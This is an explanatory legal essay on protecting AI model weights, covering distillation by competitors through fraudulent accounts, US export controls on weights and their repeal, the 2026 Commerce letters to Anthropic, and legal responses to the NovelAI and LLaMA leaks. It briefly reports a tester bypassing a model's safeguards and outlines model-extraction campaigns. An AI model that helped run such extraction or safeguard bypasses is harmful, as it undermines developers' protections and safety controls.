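Distillation is the training of one model on another model's answers. It lets a company copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. The new model has its own weights and often a different architecture. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", because developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

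The legal dispute concerns companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Suppose a developer's terms forbid customers to train competing models. A start-up opens 300 accounts with the developer under false names, pays for 2 million answers about programming and trains its own model on them. Nobody outside the developer has seen its weights.

### Copyright and the database right

The start-up copied the answers, but nobody owns copyright in most of them, because a model wrote them and American copyright law requires a human author. If an answer contains a memorised passage from a novel, the novelist has the claim. Henderson and Lemley add in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that several developers disclaim ownership of the answers or assign any rights in them to the user. A developer that has assigned its rights to the start-up would have little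 basis for suing it over them.

Copyright in the weights wouldn't help the developer either, because the start-up never copied the file and its own weights don't resemble the developer's. The European database right also fails. The start-up extracted no weights, and the model creates each answer on request, so the developer can't easily claim that it invested in obtaining existing material.

### Whether false accounts are improper means

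Trade secret law is more promising, but the developer first has to identify the secret the start-up took. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) quotes the theory that the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations", which cost billions to produce and is available only through access the owner controls. However, the start-up learns how the model answers, which the developer shows to every customer, rather than the representations themselves.

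Even if there is a secret, the start-up would rely on the rule that allows reverse engineering and say that it bought a product, studied how it works and built a competitor.

The developer's best precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. It reasoned that the website let people take only as many quotes as a human could, and compared the bot to the aerial photography in the du Pont case. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation.

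The comparison has weaknesses. The bot copied part of Compulife's existing database, whereas a model has no stored table of answers. Developers also sell access through programming interfaces made for automated use, so they can't argue that customers were allowed to query the model only at human speed.

How the start-up got access may therefore matter more than how many questions it asked. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lists misrepresentation among improper means, which fits accounts opened in invented names. Breaking the ban on training is a weaker ground, because the statute mentions breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy", and a customer who may publish the answers has no such duty. Tishler calls the effect of the terms an open question. European judges may have more room to rule for the developer, because the Trade Secrets Directive also covers conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices".

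Proof is also a problem, because the developer has a record of every question but can't see what the start-up did with the answers. Tishler expects defendants to say that they used the answers only to check their own models. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026, Elon Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and similarly said that it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

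### Contract, and the argument about competition

The start-up has broken its contract. But it paid for every answer, so the developer would have to prove losses caused by the new competitor. The contract also binds only the people who accepted it. If the start-up had bought access from a reseller, the reseller might be the only one who had agreed to the terms. Someone who finds the answers on a public website has not agreed to them.

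American copyright law also overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about how far this applies to contracts. Some courts might refuse to enforce a promise not to copy text that copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley expect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal computer-crime statute, to be of little help.

They think a ban on training competitors is even harder to enforce than a ban on harmful uses, because courts may strike it down under antitrust law or on public policy grounds. They also point out that the developers, who trained on material scraped from other people, now want to stop others from doing the same to them. If courts enforced the terms, developers would have something close to a copyright in text that nobody owns.

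A developer can answer that the ban leaves rivals free to compete, as long as they don't use its product to do so. They can train on other material or distil an open-weight model whose licence allows it. American antitrust law also usually requires harm to competition in a whole market, which is hard to show against one developer when several sell similar models. The argument that the ban harms competition is stronger if all the leading developers impose the same ban, and many do. It is much weaker against a rule that customers must give their real names.

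Developers also argue that distillation is dangerous. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as making bioweapons. This is a good reason to worry about unsafe models, but companies can also train unsafe models without distillation. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators restrict harmful uses directly than rely on developers' terms of use.

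### What developers and officials have alleged

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but published no figures. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that their R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text.

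In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It said that request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The three companies had not replied when TechInformed reported the allegations. Google described a separate attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

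Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment.

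The counts of exchanges don't show how much the answers contributed to the companies' models. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the February total, but even that could be significant, because it used only about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models of its own.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory that added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, and they think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

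Some details in this advisory are doubtful. It says that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out after mid-2025, and R1 was released in January of that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets anyone build on it. These problems don't refute the main allegation, but they are a reason not to treat every entry as established.

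Evidence from the Chinese side is harder to dismiss. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

### What Washington has done

The US government has mostly responded with warnings and advice. In a memo of 23 April 2026, Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The September advisory recommends that developers look for suspicious accounts,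 share what they find and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

The government could also put the companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The stated ground for adding DeepSeek was its contribution to China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). By mid-October the government had not listed anyone for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes other measures.

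Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop it from distilling models. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025. According to the three agencies, it had still distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.

The most advanced proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced in April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extraction counts only if the attacker gets round access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that specifically prohibit such training. Breaking the terms is enough on its own, so a developer could partly decide what counts as an attack through the terms it writes.

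The bill would require the government to identify the attackers within 180 days, and the State Department would publish their names. If officials caught a company after this first assessment, they would vote on whether to add it to the Entity List. The president could choose to freeze attackers' American property. The bill gives developers no right to sue. It applies only to foreigners, so a French laboratory that broke the terms could end up on the public list but an American one could not.

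The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Just Security noted that the bill might become part of the annual defence bill.

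Other members of Congress introduced narrower or parallel bills. The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) went to the Banking Committee on 5 August. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a July bill to help developers defend themselves together. Developers have shared little information so far because they fear breaking antitrust law. An October House bill would have the federal standards institute, NIST, write voluntary standards against distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models.

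None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report recommending imposing costs on "illicit extraction". Any bill that has not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

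No court appears to have ruled on whether distilling a competitor's model is unlawful. In May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision that directly addressed the question, and Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had gone to court to enforce its terms. Developers may be holding back partly because suing would require them to answer questions about where their own training data came from.

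Developers' technical defences may be having more effect than the law. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that stricter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American limits on the use of overseas data centres, have delayed models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. It is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the blocks. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, but that forecast does not cover the effect of the blocks.

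### What a right in the file would still be worth

If Congress gave developers an exclusive right in their weights, enforceable against everyone even after publication, the start-up with 300 accounts would not infringe it, because it never had a copy of the weights. The developer could still lose customers to a model trained on its own model's answers.

The right would still be useful against thieves, because a stolen file is worth more than a collection of answers. A thief gets all the model's abilities and can take a model that the developer has never released. A distiller needs its own chips, engineers and base model, and learns only what the answers reveal. Moonshot itself said that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 overall. The distiller also has to come back whenever the developer releases a better model, which gives the developer another chance to notice and block it.

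The developer of a model already on sale can limit distillation by checking who its customers are and controlling how much the model's answers reveal. Both measures also inconvenience honest customers, who have to prove who they are and may want to see the reasoning that the developer hides.

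## Export controls on weights, from the 2025 rule to its repeal

Copyright, the database right and trade secret law give the developer a claim that it can bring or drop. The government enforces export controls, including against the developer, so a company that sends its own weights abroad without a required licence breaks the law. If someone else exports them illegally, the developer gets no damages under these laws, because their purpose is to keep technology away from certain countries and people, whoever owns it.

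The developer and the government both want to stop foreign states from stealing the weights, but their interests can conflict when the developer wants to store weights in a foreign data centre or let its foreign engineers work on them.

The United States has tried to control AI models in two ways. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its export-control list, but it never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026 it wrote privately to one company and cut off foreign access to two models for 18 days.

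### Licences and deemed exports

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system and gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The bureau can require a licence to send an item out of the United States, to send it on from one foreign country to another, or to pass it to somebody else within a foreign country.

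The regulations also cover releases inside the United States. If a company there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, they treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this is called a deemed export. A company that lets an Indian engineer open a controlled file in San Francisco may need a licence for India, unless she is a permanent resident of the United States.

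### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of an AI model, meaning any values learned during training, if the training took at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 1 trillion weights that uses all of them for every token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

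The Bureau of Industry and Security used the number of training operations as a stand-in for what a model can do, because developers know the number in advance and models trained with more computing tend to perform better. It said it would consider better measures as they became available. It did not set the threshold lower, because weaker models were already stored worldwide and available from foreign suppliers.

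The bureau listed weights rather than architecture or code because an adversary with only the architecture and code could not use the model. Training replacement weights would take thousands of advanced chips, which the United States was also controlling. The bureau added that someone with the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, chemical weapons.

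### Who needed a licence

The entry required a licence for every destination, including close allies. The bureau reasoned that a single diversion could be disastrous, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's abilities permanently and pass on copies.

The rule is inconsistent about how the bureau would have decided applications. Under one passage of its introduction, the bureau would presume denial for every application. The regulation itself presumes denial only for recipients that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside a list of 19 places. The list consists of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Under another passage, the bureau would presume approval for the listed places.

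Most recipients from the listed places would not have needed to apply for a licence, because of an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It let companies headquartered there receive weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, as long as they stored the weights securely. A Californian developer, for example, could have kept its weights in an American cloud company's data centre in São Paulo. But it would have needed a licence to give the same weights to a Brazilian company in that city, or to that company's subsidiary in Paris, and would probably not have got one.

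The rule also let permanent regular employees of companies from the listed places work with the weights without a deemed-export licence, whatever the employees' nationality. An American laboratory could therefore have kept a Chinese engineer on the team that trained its model.

The licence requirement extended to weights that no American had produced. If a laboratory trained a model abroad on chips or servers under American export control, the weights came under American jurisdiction. A French laboratory that trained a large closed model in Finland on Nvidia's advanced chips would have needed an American licence to send it to a Brazilian customer. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on uncontrolled equipment would not have removed this requirement.

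The rule also affected cloud companies inside the United States. When an American provider trained a model for the American subsidiary of a company from an unlisted country, handing over the weights within the United States was not an export, but the subsidiary might then send them to its parent. The rule treated this as a red flag and directed the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

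### Security conditions for storage abroad

The exception applied only if the recipient stored the weights somewhere that met certain security conditions. Data centres had to meet a demanding American government standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The rule banned windows in the server core areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

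Companies also had to screen people before letting them into the building unescorted. They had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country, and look more closely at people who had worked for companies based there.

Other conditions concerned theft over a network. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the company had to work out how fast the interface needed to send data for its legitimate purpose and limit it to that rate. If someone could extract the weights at that rate in six months or less, the interface had to be a narrow one built for a purpose such as answering questions or fine-tuning.

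That six-month test was strict, and it would have applied to nearly any interface through which a developer served a large model commercially. A file of 1.56 terabytes, the size of the Kimi K3 download, would take six months to transfer at about 100 kilobytes per second, far slower than an ordinary home broadband connection. A popular chatbot probably sends text to its users at a higher combined rate than that.

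These conditions would have applied from January 2026, and only to weights stored outside the United States.

### Why published weights fell outside

A developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights. The entry excluded any model that was "published" as defined in section 734.7 of the export regulations. That exclusion applies to technology and software in general and is much older than the rule on weights.

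Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. This can happen through a library, a subscription open to everyone, a conference that any interested person can attend, or a public website. Published material is generally not subject to the regulations, so nobody needs a licence to send it anywhere. The few exceptions include some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns.

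An ordinary open-weight release on Hugging Face seems to meet this test. Some licences add conditions. Moonshot's, for example, requires large companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to Kimi K3. Such a condition probably doesn't change the result, because it limits what a company may do with the model rather than who can receive it. A developer that sends weights only to researchers it has approved, and forbids them to share the file, has not published the weights.

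Section 734.7 is less clear about leaks. Its test is whether information is available to the public, and it does not expressly require the owner to have released it. If a thief posts the weights on a public website, people who later download and share them could argue that the weights were already published. The thief would have a weaker argument, since the weights were still secret when the thief took them.

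The exclusion made the 2025 rule look odd, because a developer needed a licence to give its weights to one company in Brazil but could post them where anyone in Beijing could download them. The bureau replied that no open-weight model was known to have passed 10²⁶ operations, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being, since small research groups could study the models and small companies could adapt them for uses such as translation, and it said the government would keep monitoring the risks. A ban on publication would also have raised free-speech objections.

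Developers could privately train published weights further without bringing them under the entry, provided they added no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add another 10²⁶ and keep the result secret without needing an export licence.

### Why weaker closed models fell outside too

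The entry also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. In the example just given, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would not have needed a licence, although it was well above the basic threshold. The bureau reasoned that nobody with bad intentions would bother to steal a model when a better one was free. The entry would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time somebody released a stronger open one.

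The exclusion makes sense as policy, but its measure was awkward. The bureau described it as covering less powerful models, whereas the entry compared numbers of training operations. The bureau said that closed developers had private techniques for getting more ability out of the same computing. A developer with very good techniques might have built a model that was better than any open one with fewer operations than the entry required for control. Developers could classify their own models or ask the bureau to do it, so these cases would probably have led to disputes.

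### How the entry ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, so in practice no developer ever had to apply for a licence under ECCN 4E091.

That announcement did not repeal the rule, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had published the announcement in two versions, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. It had not taken the legal steps needed to complete the rescission, so the rule was still in effect. Many writers nonetheless treat the announcement as the repeal, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein,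 2026) even says that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on taking office.

The office also decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The decision, dated 12 May 2026, did not lead Commerce to start enforcing the entry, but it means that weights were still on the control list when Commerce acted against Anthropic a month later.

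The bureau removed the entry on 19 November 2026 in an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule repealed most of the 2025 rule, including several licence exceptions. The bureau kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips. People can comment until 19 January 2027.

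The November rule moved the controls from models to the machines that train and run them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A Chinese company that rents more than that in Malaysia could lose its access, but American developers can send closed weights there without a licence in most cases.

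### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

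The letter covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick had used what lawyers call an is-informed letter, which lets the bureau tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without a public rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters often preceded a broader public rule, but no earlier one had covered every foreigner in the world.

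On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick, calling the decision "a significant new application of export control authorities" to advanced AI (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

A second letter, dated 26 June, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and share it with their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model again. The approved organisations included American companies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model for the general public, remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models, and he reserved the right to change the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

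Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, dated 30 June and quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again the same day. Commerce had imposed, relaxed and removed a worldwide restriction in 18 days without publishing a rule.

### The government's defence

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. In Rozenshtein's report of that account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could bypass Fable's safeguards, which Sacks said made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

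Anthropic said that the tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards, which revealed a few minor software flaws. It said that the government already knew of these flaws and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

This dispute is hard to judge without the test results. The government's concern was plausible, since a model that can find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It was also in a separate conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These facts give some support to the suspicion that Commerce singled the company out.

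Even if Sacks was right about the danger, his account explains why the government wanted to act, not what law allowed it to.

### The legal grounds for the letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, a provision of the 2018 Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

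Section 744.22 is a poor basis for a worldwide ban. The risk that Chinese military intelligence will use a model is a reason to restrict exports to China, and perhaps to countries through which China might get access, but it is a much weaker reason to require a licence for a Canadian lawyer. Commerce could reply that a spy can easily pose as a Canadian online, but it did not make that argument in the letter. The interim-controls provision seems a better basis because it is not tied to particular countries.

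Commerce did not rely on ECCN 4E091, although the entry was still in force. The entry would not have achieved what Commerce wanted, because it covered weights, which Anthropic's users never receive. It also exempted the permanent employees of American companies, whom the letter included. In 2025 the bureau had even presented continued foreign access through online services as an advantage of its rule.

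### Whether using a model is an export

Both legal grounds required Commerce to show that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. A user of Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, while the weights, architecture and code stay on the developer's servers.

The bureau had long said that this kind of use is not an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software and computing power as a service outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that this applied as long as foreign users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In a 2016 rule, the bureau also said that "potential access" to technology is not a release of it, because it reveals nothing. The opinions were still on the bureau's website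 in June 2026. The bureau may change its position, but it gave no reason in the letter for doing so.

A foreign company that distils Fable ends up with different weights and has received, at most, information about how Fable behaves. Commerce might still argue that using a model is equivalent to receiving it, because the user can distil it. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code for ordinary software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a great deal of work.

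Under another theory, the model's answers are the export. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. If other export rules control a hacking tool, a model's instructions to a foreign user for building it may count as an export of controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this argument could cover some of Fable's answers. It seems the most promising argument for a narrow restriction, because the user actually receives the answer. But the letter named the models without identifying which answers were dangerous or which controlled items they would help to build. The theory can hardly justify a ban that also covers harmless requests, such as asking Fable for help with a lease.

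A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend legally, because weights are a file, which a developer can plainly transfer. It would not have affected the public, but it would have kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from accessing the weights. Rozenshtein points out that some of those engineers might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software because so many people were using Fable. That seems doubtful, because the model's millions of users could not copy it or pass it on, so the weights were as secret as before.

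In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats it as a sign that Commerce lacked this power, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about whether a power already exists. Even if the bill became law, Commerce would still have to decide which models to restrict and for whom.

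The November rule did not resolve the question. It controls chip shipments according to who will use the chips, so the bureau did not have to say that renting a chip is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the bureau's older position without ending it. The bureau's position on remotely used software, the closest case to a chatbot, seems unchanged.

### The Legion lawsuit

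Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, makes litigation software and had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

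The 2018 Act makes such cases difficult because it exempts export-control decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. A court will not review whether Commerce weighed the evidence sensibly, so Legion had to argue that Commerce lacked the power to issue the order.

It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". A separate emergency-powers law, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners, protects the exchange of such materials. This argument would matter more if the government tried again with sanctions. The Treasury already bans some cloud services for Russia under the emergency law, so sanctions might cover remote use of a model more easily than export controls do.

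No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government has a good argument that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that a defendant can't escape a lawsuit by stopping something it remains free to do again. The letter of 26 June supports that reply because Lutnick expressly kept the right to adjust the licence requirements. If the case ends without a decision, the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

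### What power remains without a list entry

Since 19 November 2026, an American developer has generally been free to send closed weights to an ordinary company in Brazil or India. The repeal must also have ended the US claim of jurisdiction over weights trained abroad, because that claim applied only to models covered by the entry.

Unlisted technology can still need a licence, depending on who receives it and what they will use it for. The regulations restrict exports of almost anything to embargoed countries, companies on the Entity List and weapons programmes. A developer or thief who sent model weights to a Chinese military laboratory would therefore still violate export controls. A thief who sold them to a private company in Brazil would now probably violate only other laws.

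The bureau can also send another is-informed letter. A letter requiring a developer to get a licence before transferring a weights file to a particular company in China would be much easier to defend than the June order, because it would concern a real transfer and a country named in the regulations. The bureau could act within a day and would not have to tell the public.

For a more general control, the government could add a new list entry without asking for comments first, as it did in January 2025. Mayer Brown suggests that it might use 0Y521, a holding category for items without a permanent classification yet. All developers would then at least know which abilities worry the government.

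The government may be able to limit a model's release without an order. On 26 June, the day the government partly lifted the ban on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. Such a request was difficult to refuse two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises this mixture of emergency controls and private pressure because the government has no standard process for testing models and choosing a proportionate response.

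These powers do little to help a developer that has lost its weights. The developer can ask Commerce to put the buyer on the Entity List or to warn American companies against dealing with the buyer, but it can't make Commerce act. An export licence requirement also doesn't help recover a file that is already abroad.

### The European Union and China

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) controls goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its control list follows international agreements and is organised much like the American one, but has never included an equivalent of ECCN 4E091. A national authority can still require a licence for an unlisted item, for example if it may be intended for chemical weapons or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A member state can also add its own controls for reasons of public security.

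Sending a file electronically to someone outside the EU, or making it available to them online, counts as an export. But the list's controls on technology and software do not apply to material already in the public domain, an exemption that has much the same effect for open weights as section 734.7. The EU also has no general deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in Paris can usually let a Chinese engineer work on its weights in the office, although it may need a licence if she takes a controlled file to Shanghai.

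China controls exports by field of technology rather than by the amount of computing used in training. In August 2020 it added several AI techniques to its catalogue of restricted technologies, including speech synthesis and systems that recommend content to users based on their data. Observers connected the change with American pressure on ByteDance to sell TikTok, because it meant ByteDance might need Beijing's permission to hand over the app's recommendation algorithm. The catalogue does not mention weights, but a trained recommendation model could well count as restricted technology. It is less clear whether the catalogue covers general-purpose language models, and Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of such models for anyone to download.

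## What the law achieved after real leaks

After the three best-known leaks of model weights, two of the owners sent copyright takedown notices and the third took no public legal action. Hosts often removed what the owners complained about, but copies kept circulating. Export controls and trade secret lawsuits played no visible part, and none of the disputes appears to have led to a court ruling on whether anyone owns weights.

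### NovelAI

Anlatan, a small American company, runs NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images. It launched the image generator on 3 October 2022, using its own version of the open model Stable Diffusion. Three days later the company suffered a data breach, and people were soon sharing its source code and checkpoints (saved weights).

On 12 November, Anlatan complained to Google that people were distributing the checkpoints through notebooks on Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a forum post on Hugging Face, copies the complaints from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Other users dismissed the post as spam, but it gives Lumen's reference numbers. In one complaint, Anlatan said that Google's form would not accept the address of a Colab notebook. It is unclear whether Google removed anything.

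At the end of November, Anlatan (2022) sent GitHub a notice about one repository (a project's collection of files) and 23 forks (other users' copies of it). Anlatan wrote that the repository linked to its leaked software and contained some of its back-end code, "copy and pasted". Anlatan had caught the same user once before. GitHub gave some or all of the repositories' owners a chance to make changes before it disabled anything.

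The back-end code gave Anlatan a better legal argument than the weights did, because programmers had presumably written it. An owner whose weights leak alongside ordinary code can base its notice on the code and may get the links to the weights removed too. The user who posted the links can get round this by deleting the code and reposting them. Anlatan sent this notice eight weeks after the breach, by which time anyone who wanted the checkpoints had had plenty of time to download them.

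### LLaMA

Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied through an online form. In early March, a user called "llamanon" posted two versions, with 7 billion and 65 billion weights, on the anonymous forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page, beside the application form, to "save bandwidth".

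On 20 March, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about llama-dl, a tool for downloading the leaked weights. Meta identified the work only by LLaMA's name and a link to its announcement. It claimed to own copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights but did not explain how copyright could cover the numbers in a weights file.

GitHub disabled llama-dl and its forks, 403 repositories in all. Under its *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub disables forks only if the notice expressly includes them. Meta's contractor had included them by stating that it had reviewed a representative number of forks and believed that all or most infringed.

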